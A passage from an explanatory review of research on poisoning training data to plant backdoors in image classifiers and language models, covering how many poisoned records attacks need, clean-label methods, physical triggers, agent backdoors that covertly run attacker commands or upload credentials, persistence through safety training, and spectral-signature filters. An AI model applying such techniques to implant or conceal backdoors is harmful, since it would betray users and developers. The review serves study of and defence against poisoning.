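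The trigger still did damage, but much less. The network made more mistakes when the square was there but still classified most of those signs correctly. The paper's abstract reports a larger drop in accuracy, 25 per cent, which the researchers got by multiplying the weights feeding the trigger units by 20, something an attacker who can only add training records can't do.

### Fifty-seven records among 600,000

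Chen and colleagues studied attacks by an insider who has no control over training, using about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people taken from YouTube videos. In the easiest attack, they added five slightly varied copies of one person's photograph under somebody else's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained model gave the wrong name to every new variation of that photograph.

A backdoor that works for anyone needs more records, because the model has to learn to respond to the accessory regardless of the face. Editing a medium-sized pair of glasses onto 57 pictures of different people gave an attack success rate of around 90 per cent. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.5 and 98 per cent, about the same as without poisoning.

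The number of poisoned records needed depends heavily on the trigger. To make the poisoned pictures less conspicuous, Chen and colleagues faded the glasses to 20 per cent opacity in the training data and used them at full strength in the test. Fifty-seven records were still enough for purple sunglasses, but with large black-framed glasses the success rate was only 7 per cent. The researchers suggest sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the eyes. With 577 records, every pair they tested exceeded 90 per cent.

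If the target had the dataset's average of around 470 pictures per person, the 57 poisoned pictures would make up about 11 per cent of those under the target's name, though they were only about 0.01 per cent of all 600,000. The training program drew 90 pictures of each person for every pass over the data, to give everybody equal weight. Adding more people to the dataset would not change the 11 per cent, but adding more pictures of the target person would reduce it.

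### Records with nothing visibly wrong

All of these attacks used false labels, which a person checking the records might spot. Clean-label attacks avoid this. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, altered pictures so slightly that a person would still give them the correct label. Before its last layer decides on an answer, a network converts each picture into a list of numbers, its features. The attack looks for a picture $p$ whose features match those of a quite different picture:

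$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - b \rVert^2.$$

Here $b$ is an ordinary picture of a dog, $t$ is the picture of a fish that the attacker wants the model to call a dog, and $f$ computes the features. The first term brings the altered picture's features close to the fish's, and the second keeps the picture looking like the dog. A reviewer correctly labels it "dog". Training then moves the boundary between the two classes until the altered picture is on the dog side, and the fish, which has almost the same features, ends up there too.

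When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer, one altered picture in a training set of 1,801 was enough for the attack to succeed in all 1,099 trials. The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who had the exact feature layers that the victim would use, and the last layer had more weights than there were training pictures. When they retrained every layer, a single picture failed, because training changed the features and separated the altered dog picture from the target fish picture. With 50 altered pictures, each containing a faint overlay of the target, the attack succeeded about 60 per cent of the time. This attack is targeted poisoning and involves no trigger.

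Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, got a real backdoor out of correctly labelled pictures in which the trigger never appears. The attacker trains a substitute model and calculates how its weights would have to change for it to misclassify pictures with a small coloured patch. The attacker then adjusts the training pictures so that ordinary training on them changes the weights in nearly the same direction. If $g_{\text{poison}}$ is the change that training on the altered pictures would cause and $g_{\text{attack}}$ the change the attacker wants, the method minimises

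$$1 - \frac{g_{\text{poison}} \cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{poison}} \rVert\, \lVert g_{\text{attack}} \rVert},$$

which is zero when the two point the same way. The patch appears for the first time when somebody uses the finished model.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes, Sleeper Agent had an attack success rate of 85 per cent with 500 altered pictures and 25 per cent with 50. Two older clean-label methods reached about 4 per cent in the same test with 500 altered pictures. If the attacker didn't know the design of the victim's network, Sleeper Agent's success rate fell to between 30 and 58 per cent, depending on how many substitute models the attacker used. On the much larger ImageNet, altering 0.05 per cent of the pictures gave a success rate of 44 per cent, and accuracy on unaltered pictures dropped by about two percentage points.

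### What a human reviewer can catch

Manual review can catch a false-label attack if the reviewer happens to see a poisoned record and recognises that the label is false. Anyone can spot a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign. Face databases are probably harder to review than most, because a photograph of a stranger under another stranger's name looks normal.

Reviewers who check only a sample may also miss every poisoned record. If they check a random share $q$ of the records and $m$ are poisoned, the chance of finding at least one is $1-(1-q)^m$. Checking 1 per cent of Chen and colleagues' dataset, about 6,000 pictures, gives a 44 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 57 pictures with glasses, and a 5 per cent chance of finding a poisoned record in the five-record attack. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one of the 57, reviewers would have to check about 31,000 pictures.

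Someone who finds a clean-label poisoned record may still not recognise it, because its label is correct and the trigger is absent. But the alterations are sometimes visible. Souri and colleagues let each colour value change by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255, and they cite evidence that people can detect poisoned pictures effectively. When they halved the limit to 8 steps, the attack's success rate fell from 85 to 37 per cent. Close inspection, where a dataset is small enough to allow it, therefore makes the attack harder by pushing attackers towards smaller changes.

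### Real objects on real faces

Most of these triggers were digital edits. Tests with real objects are more relevant to surveillance, because a person walking past a camera can't edit the image. Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in real glasses from five angles, and tested each friend on a model that had not been trained on that person's photographs. With 40 poisoned records, two of the five passed as the target in every photograph with sunglasses. The other three never passed in every photograph, even with 200 poisoned records. Reading glasses worked less well than sunglasses.

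In a larger test, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven everyday objects as triggers. When photographs with the trigger made up a quarter of the training data, sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, white tape and two temporary tattoos each succeeded at least 98 per cent of the time on one common network. Earrings succeeded 69 per cent of the time and also reduced accuracy on photographs without the trigger.

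The earrings failed because they sit at the edge of the face, and the model relied mostly on the middle. When the researchers digitally moved the sunglasses off the face, the attack's success rate fell from 99 to 81 per cent. By the same reasoning, the US Army's ball cap, which sits above the face, might be a poorer trigger than sunglasses, though nobody in the study wore one.

Wenger and colleagues conclude that an attacker must control 15 to 25 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.01 per cent for Chen and colleagues. The two studies are close in the absolute number of poisoned photographs, because Wenger and colleagues used a much smaller training set. It had only about 430 clean photographs, so their rates correspond to roughly 75 to 140 poisoned ones.

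Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, found that attacks with a fixed trigger become far less effective if the trigger's position or appearance differs from that in the training images. This is consistent with the other results, because Wenger and colleagues photographed their objects indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds, so the model trained on a trigger that already varied. An attacker who pastes the same digital sticker into every record should expect a real sticker to work less well. The physical attacks also lacked the advantage of clean labels, since all those before *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) relied on false labels, according to that paper.

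### Satellite, aerial and radar images

There is less evidence about overhead images, the kind armed forces use most. *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (2023) lists backdoors among the least studied attacks on them. The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes what it calls the first backdoor experiments on satellite images. These applied the BadNets method, which alters pictures and gives them false labels, to datasets on land use and road quality. The review concludes that backdoors can seriously threaten this kind of classification.

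A later attack in the same review hides a second image by blending it into the whole satellite picture. An attacker on the ground could not reproduce this effect with an object. They would have to alter the image after the satellite took it, or use a trigger large enough to be visible from orbit, because a sticker or a hat would usually be smaller than a pixel.

*Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) simulated poisoning in MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles developed by DARPA and the US Air Force's research laboratory. The simulation added background noise that varied by vehicle type and left the vehicles themselves unchanged. A model could then learn to identify a tank from the ground around it.

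### Which findings hold for newer models

The basic result from 2017 has carried over to newer kinds of vision model. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) tested models that label every pixel, including transformers (the design behind most current language models) and SAM (a widely used general-purpose segmentation model). The attacks had consistently high success rates and left normal performance intact. Research on object detectors, which find and label several things in one image, is at an earlier stage, according to *CIS-BA* (2025). However, researchers have already used a T-shirt as a physical trigger for them. Such an attack may make the detector miss an object entirely, which could be worse for surveillance than misidentifying it.

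Vision-language models take a picture and a question and write an answer. *Phantasia* (2026) defines a backdoor for them almost exactly as for a classifier, except that the attacker's "label" is a piece of text inside the answer. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) describes an effective attack that uses only poisoned data. Other attacks also require control over training, which an outsider who plants pictures on the web doesn't have. For example, the VLOOD method in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) achieves high success rates, but it also changes the training procedure.

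Such tests can use a lot of poisoned data. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark with five attack goals, ranging from forced refusals to false descriptions of a picture. It allows up to 5 per cent poisoned data when fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023. That limit is about 500 times the rate in the glasses experiment. The closest evidence for pretraining on web-scale data is Carlini and colleagues' test with 1,000 swapped pictures, but that test used no trigger.

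Retraining may protect less than the results for Swedish signs suggest. Many current systems reuse one pretrained image encoder, the component that turns pictures into features, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that a single compromised encoder passes its backdoor to every task built on it. However, the attacker may have controlled the encoder's training, so the danger comes partly from downloading models from untrusted sources.

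### Small datasets and an attacker who is already inside

*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) observes that poisoning attacks depend on being able to inject data, and a success rate of 90 per cent does not measure how likely an attacker is to manage that. Images are also easy to attack. Chadha, in *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, a poster for the defence contractor Peraton, cites the stop sign example but adds that attacks on cybersecurity models are much harder, because an altered program still has to do what the original did.

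Much of the work uses small standard datasets. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) names image classification as the most studied task, partly because benchmarks such as CIFAR and ImageNet make experiments easy to repeat. The table compares the main results. The target-label shares are estimates that assume clean records are spread evenly across labels.

| Experiment | Poisoned records | Share of training set | Share of target label | Success rate |
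|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's photograph under another name | 5 | 0.0008% | about 1% | 100% |
| Glasses edited onto faces | 57 | 0.01% | about 11% | about 90% |
| Real objects on faces | about 140 | 25% | about 77% | 98–100% for six of seven objects |
| Clean-label, one target picture, last layer retrained | 1 | 0.06% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Clean-label, one target picture, all layers retrained | 50 | 0.1% | 1% | about 60% |
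| Hidden trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | about 640 | 0.05% | about 50% | 44% |

Attacks succeeded at poisoning rates from under a thousandth of a per cent to 25 per cent, so there is no single rate below which a dataset is safe. But the experiments differ in their triggers, networks and goals as well as in dataset size. The two hidden-trigger experiments come closest to a fair comparison because they used similar numbers of poisoned pictures, while the second dataset, ImageNet, was about 25 times larger. The success rate roughly halved on ImageNet, but ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes and far more detailed pictures. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the same kind of model on increasingly large datasets while keeping the poisoned records the same.

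## Experiments on language models: whether a larger dataset dilutes the poison

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a language model's training text. If that were right, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, calls for about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter (another name for a weight).

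By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. An attacker who had to supply 0.1 per cent of the text would need about 7,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to poison the smaller model and 155,000 to poison the larger one.

### What 0.1 per cent achieved

The figure of 0.1 per cent comes from an earlier paper, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of public text mixed with imitation conversations between a user and an assistant. They then turned each model into a chatbot with two rounds of clean training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimisation then adjusted its weights to favour the better answer in each of many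 pairs.

Each poisoned model's training data contained one of four attacks. Three used a trigger phrase meant to make the chatbot produce gibberish, repeat its confidential instructions or comply with harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and was meant to make the chatbot favour one product over a rival, or a false claim over the truth, for any user.

Zhang and colleagues identified gibberish by its perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a second language model. If that model gives each token $w_t$ the probability $p$ after seeing the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

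$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 100 means the typical token had a one in a hundred chance of coming next. The researchers counted any text with a perplexity above 100 as gibberish.

The poisoned chatbots answered with gibberish up to 100 per cent of the time when the prompt contained the trigger, and their answers to prompts without it had about the same perplexity as those of unpoisoned chatbots. The backdoor for repeating instructions and the slanted comparisons also survived the clean training, so three of the four aims succeeded. The backdoor for harmful requests did not survive. The trigger still changed the chatbot's answers, often into incoherent text, but did not make them measurably less safe.

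Zhang and colleagues then tried lower poisoning rates for the gibberish attack. A rate of 0.01 per cent worked about as well as 0.1 per cent, and 0.001 per cent was still clearly effective. But every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so each rate always meant the same number of poisoned tokens (one million at 0.001 per cent). The results couldn't show whether the attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned tokens or on their number.

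### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities gave larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents, so the poisoned share of the data fell as the models grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends for its size. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. The researchers poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and trained each version three times, for a total of 72 models.

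The researchers used the gibberish backdoor because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model became a chatbot. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a long string of random tokens. To test a model, they had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly incoherent.

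With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so the poisoning rates were

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \text{ billion}} = \frac{420{,}000}{260 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

for the largest model and

$$\frac{420{,}000}{12 \text{ billion}} = 0.0035\%$$

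for the 600-million-parameter model on its recommended amount of text. The rate fell by a factor of about 22 and the attack worked just as well. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training in models of all sizes, after they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the number needed for a successful attack could still grow slowly with model size. At each size the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents, so an attack on the largest model may need up to two and a half times as many as an attack on the smallest. That is far less than the 22-fold increase that would be needed if the poison had to make up a fixed percentage of the training data.

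### Switching to German, and poisoned fine-tuning

Producing gibberish is a crude failure, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned records the model had processed, whatever the poisoning rate.

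Souly and colleagues repeated this from three checkpoints, one of which had already trained on four times as much clean text as another. When they held the size of each weight adjustment constant, all three learned the backdoor after about the same amount of poisoned data. Putting many poisoned records in a single training step made each one less effective. They suggest that a model needs several successive adjustments to learn the behaviour. If so, it would help an attacker to have the poisoned documents thinly scattered through a web-scale dataset, as they usually would be.

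For fine-tuning, they used Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. They increased the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 records, which had little effect on the attack success rate. A formula they fitted to the results, for $m$ poisoned records in a set of $n$, is

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{m}}.$$

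According to this formula, an attack needs about 30 poisoned records in a set of 1,000 to succeed 80 per cent of the time, and 34 in a set of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so it isn't safe to extrapolate this one to billions of records.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. At all three dataset sizes, again from 1,000 to 100,000 records, the success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned records. The learning rate, which controls how far each record moves the weights, made more difference than dataset size. In a set of 1,000 records, lowering it to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number of poisoned records required from 20 to 90. The number required is therefore nearly constant only if the developer trains in the same way.

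### Whether larger models learn from fewer examples

Souly and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model on 6, 12 and 24 billion tokens, and 250 poisoned documents were enough each time. They suggest that more clean text could weaken the poison, but that larger models may offset this by learning more from each example. Model size cannot explain why the extra text did not dilute the poison in this experiment, because it stayed the same.

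A simpler explanation is that clean records hardly ever contain the rare phrase, just as clean images of digits hardly ever contain the bright pixel, so they do little to undo the backdoor. The size of the dataset could still have an effect, and several later experiments found one.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor in models that they then trained as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The trigger made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. When the trigger was a company's name in a file path, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9 per cent for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 per cent for the one with 4 billion. A prompt counted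 as a success if the agent obeyed at least once in 32 attempts, so these rates are higher than the chance of success on a single attempt.

Larger models were also easier to backdoor in fine-tuning tests. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor required 23 poisoned examples in a 1.5-billion-parameter model but 15 or fewer in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes earlier work in which a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden behaviours much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

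The effect of model size differs between experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor for repeating instructions, but found no clear pattern for their other attacks. Graf and colleagues tested poison that slants comparisons and found that larger models retained less of its effect after fine-tuning. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, retained about 40 per cent of the original effect, while those with 709 million or more retained under 15 per cent.

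Larger models probably learn some backdoors, especially complicated ones, from fewer examples. But none of these later experiments directly tests Souly and colleagues' suggestion. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amounts of text and poison, so their results show an effect of model size but not whether extra clean text dilutes a backdoor.

### Clean records that help the attacker

Under some conditions, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with handwritten digits. The researchers trained a small network on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch added and labelled "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When the patch appeared on those last four digits, the network called only 9.8 per cent of them "7". After the researchers added 9,000 ordinary, correctly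 labelled images of 0 to 4, the share rose to 60.5 per cent, and the network almost never answered "7" without the patch.

To explain the increase, Clarke and colleagues use a simple regression model. Suppose that the strength of the unwanted behaviour is

$$a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger},$$

where "task" is 1 for the kind of input the poisoned records contain and "trigger" is 1 if the patch is present. Every poisoned record has both, so training requires only that $a + b = 1$, and the model can attribute the behaviour to the task instead of the trigger. Clean records of the same task have no trigger and no unwanted behaviour, which requires $a = 0$. The only solution left is $b = 1$, meaning that the trigger alone causes the behaviour.

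The researchers found the same effect in language models. In one experiment, they instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. Training another copy on these lists never made it answer in German. When they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users to the training data, the trained model gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

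Clean data strengthened the backdoor only if it resembled the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions weakened the backdoor, and no amount of clean data strengthened it if there were too few poisoned examples. The experiments show that a developer cannot judge poisoned records by training on them separately, because they may become dangerous only in combination with clean ones. But these experiments fine-tuned small models, and they don't show that ordinary web text would strengthen a backdoor during pretraining.

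*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar role for clean data in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter agent. When the computer's date reached a certain year, the backdoor made the agent secretly upload the user's passwords and other credentials while completing the requested task. The paper counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90 per cent of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and installation became common from about 1,000. The poisoning rate did not predict whether the backdoor was installed.

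The backdoor was more likely to stay hidden when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. In that case, 31 of the 36 successfully backdoored models misbehaved on no more than 2 per cent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit. Near the threshold, chance also affected how often the attack succeeded. Four runs with identical data had success rates from 23 to 99.7 per cent, although their training losses were almost the same.

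In the experiments that varied the amount of clean data, the amount had little effect on how many poisoned records an attack required, but that number depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants to implant and on the training method.

| Experiment | Hidden behaviour | Amount of data | Poisoned records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish | 6 billion to 260 billion tokens | More than 100, at most 250 |
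| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 | Complying with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 records | About 30 to 34 for 80% success, by the fitted formula |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo | Switching to German | 1,000 to 100,000 records | 50 to 90 for 80% success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning Qwen3-4B | Secretly uploading credentials | 795 to 3,181 clean records | At least 750, commonly about 1,000 |

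The last row is the weakest evidence about dataset size, because Pallakonda and colleagues varied the clean data only fourfold.

### Where the percentage still matters

Clean data does seem to protect against poisoning that has no trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison damages a language model's ordinary performance. Writing $\epsilon$ for the poisoning rate and $P$ for perplexity on clean text, they found that the damage approximately followed

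$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \;\approx\; C\,\epsilon^{a},$$

with values of $C$ and $a$ that changed with the size of the model and the length of training. If an attacker adds a fixed number of records to a growing dataset, $\epsilon$ shrinks and so does the damage.

Slanted comparisons may also depend on the percentage of poisoned text. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and increased the training text in proportion to model size. At a fixed poisoning rate, the largest model therefore received 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest, yet before fine-tuning the bias was about equally strong in both. If only the number of poisoned tokens mattered, the bias should have been stronger in the largest model, unless the smaller models were already as biased as they could become.

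The difference likely arises because a model learns about aircraft makers or drug companies from many clean documents, which weaken the effect of false claims about them. A made-up trigger phrase doesn't appear in clean documents, so nothing offsets the poison. The assumption that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, whatever the dataset's size, is therefore safer for rare triggers than for common ones.

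### How a larger dataset can widen the opening

If the number of poisoned records an attacker needs stays at $k$, a larger dataset may make the attack easier. Suppose that an attacker can alter a fixed share $s$ of whatever sources the developer collects. In a dataset of $n$ records, $sn$ of them are then within reach, and the attack becomes possible once

$$sn \geq k.$$

An attacker who controls 0.01 per cent of the records, for example, can poison 40,000 records in a dataset of 400 million, which is 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed. In a dataset of 1 million, the same share is 100 records, which was not enough in their tests.

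Souly and colleagues measured the requirement, $k$, for one behaviour in text datasets of up to 260 billion tokens. The constant share, $s$, is an assumption. The study of expired domains measured the share an attacker could control in image datasets, and that share varied between them. The same budget would have bought control of only slightly more pictures in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M, although LAION-2B-en is nearly six times larger.

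The argument doesn't depend on the share staying constant, however. As long as the attacker can reach at least $k$ records, adding clean records gives no protection against this kind of backdoor. Larger datasets would help indirectly if their makers filtered them more strictly or chose sources more carefully, but these training experiments did not examine that possibility.

Zhang and colleagues argued that attackers could poison a share as large as 0.1 per cent of a pretraining dataset. They started from an estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia, and multiplied it by Wikipedia's 4.3 per cent share of one training dataset to get 0.27 per cent. This result is probably too high, because the Wikipedia estimate does not describe what one attacker could alter at once. But an attack that requires only 250 documents is plausible without such a large share.

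### Harder behaviours, larger models and filters

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours in their pretraining experiments, and they note that more complex ones may need more data. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this is right. In one run, Hu and colleagues planted 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens of poisoned text that Souly and colleagues used. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the finished agent ran the attacker's command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

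The comparison is inexact because Hu and colleagues tested their agents after further clean training and Souly and colleagues tested theirs before it. The 1.4 per cent figure also comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as much poison produced only 0.8 per cent. Still, 250 documents should not serve as a general estimate for backdoors that make an agent carry out an attacker's commands.

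Souly and colleagues' largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the later pretraining experiments stopped at 4 billion (Hu and colleagues) and 1.3 billion (Graf and colleagues). Hu and colleagues note that the leading commercial models are orders of magnitude larger. Developers may also use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Zhang and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens, which was 5 per cent of a full training run for the 7-billion-parameter model they copied. A full run would therefore use about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 290 per parameter. In a dataset of that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.00002 per cent, an eighth of the lowest share at which Souly and colleagues showed them to work.

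They also put the poisoned documents straight into the training set, as though all of them had passed the developer's filters. An attacker outside the company would have to plant many more than 250 on the web, because filters and crawlers discard most pages. Random tokens are also easy to defend against. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter based on perplexity might catch them, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting web pages removed this kind of poison. Poisoned documents that read like ordinary prose would be harder to filter out, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 of them would be enough during pretraining.

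### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers usually keep training a model on clean data after pretraining, so a backdoor has to survive that training to affect users. Souly and colleagues first continued pretraining their Pythia models on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one test, clean training also made the model less likely to react to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which made the remaining backdoor harder to discover by accident.

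Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective. When the researchers put all the poisoned records at the beginning of Llama's fine-tuning, a further 100,000 clean records reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They also imitated safety training of models by training them on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor that caused a switch to German, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30 per cent. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero.

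This training did not include the trigger, but it directly discouraged the backdoor's effect, which was answering in German. That may also explain Zhang and colleagues' mixed results. Their clean training taught the chatbots to refuse harmful requests, which removed the backdoor for harmful requests but not the one that produced gibberish. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers further support. It describes a backdoor that made chatbots comply with harmful requests more than 90 per cent of the time after fine-tuning with about 90 poisoned examples. Clean preference training on harmless answers then deactivated the backdoor.

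The best-known opposing evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to behave badly when a trigger appeared. According to *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (which uses inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour). Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors survived best in larger models and in those that had learned to reason in hidden notes before answering.

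Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, as Hubinger and colleagues found, but they planted theirs after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues object that a real attacker may not have such access. They planted a backdoor during pretraining to make models comply with harmful requests, and it did not last. The two studies also used different models and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference mattered most.

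Hu and colleagues have since shown that a more serious backdoor from pretraining can survive all the later training used to build an agent. They trained a poisoned 4-billion-parameter model on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. With the company's name as the trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 per cent of the time after the successive stages. Poisoned documents that described the harmful command as a normal procedure worked much better than imitation conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training teaches an agent how to use tools without correcting what it wrongly learned about when to use that command.

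Souly and colleagues report that their backdoors largely disappeared under simulated safety training. They explicitly disclaim having shown that pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning and preference training, though they have been cited as showing it. The strong evidence of survival comes from Hu and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues, who mostly poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. For Hu and colleagues, whose documents were about 200 tokens long, that is roughly 500,000 documents.

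Reinforcement learning may strengthen a backdoor that fine-tuning has weakened. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) tested agents that write software. Fine-tuning on clean data greatly reduced the attack success rate, but subsequent reinforcement learning sometimes preserved the remaining success rate and in some settings increased it. A developer who tests for a known backdoor after fine-tuning would therefore need to test again after reinforcement learning.

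## Experiments on finding and removing poisoned records

Later training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so a developer has reason to look for the poisoned records. This requires access to the training data, which the buyer of a finished model often lacks. IARPA's TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models for that reason. Reese and colleagues write that searching for poisoned data was outside the programme's initial scope, apart from limited exploration. The evidence therefore comes mostly from separate academic studies, in which researchers poison a dataset, run a filter over it and count what the filter catches.

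### Spectral signatures

A model that has learned a backdoor responds strongly to the trigger, and this response can give the poisoned records away. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned the idea into a filter. The developer trains a model on the whole dataset, poison included, and takes all the records with one label, such as the photographs labelled "Frank Smith". For each record $x_i$, a late layer of the model produces a list of numbers $R(x_i)$, the record's internal representation. The developer calculates the average $\hat{R}$ of these lists and finds the direction $v$ along which they vary most. Each record then gets an outlier score,

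$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

which measures how far it lies from the average along that direction. The developer removes the records with the highest scores, repeats this for every label and trains a new model on what is left. The number to remove is one and a half times the largest number of poisoned records that the developer thinks a label could contain.

Suppose a model represents each photograph by two numbers, one for the face and one for the cap. Of ten photographs labelled "Frank Smith", four are at $(1, 0)$, four are at $(-1, 0)$, and two poisoned ones are at $(0, 5)$. The average is $(0, 1)$. The cap number varies most, so the direction of greatest variation is $v = (0, 1)$. A clean photograph scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and a poisoned one scores $(5-1)^2 = 16$. A developer who expects up to two poisoned records removes the three with the highest scores, which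 include both poisoned photographs and one clean one.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per label. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small coloured mark, to one label. In their main results, the attack success rate before filtering was between 74 and 99.9 per cent. After filtering and retraining, it was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained without poison, and accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 92 to 93 per cent. The filter usually missed ten or fewer poisoned pictures. In the worst case it missed 57 of 250, but the attack success rate still fell from 74 to 2 per cent. The same calculation on the raw pixels found nothing, because the trigger stands out only after a model has learned to respond to it.

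The method also needs the poison to make up a reasonable share of its label. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poison}} \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

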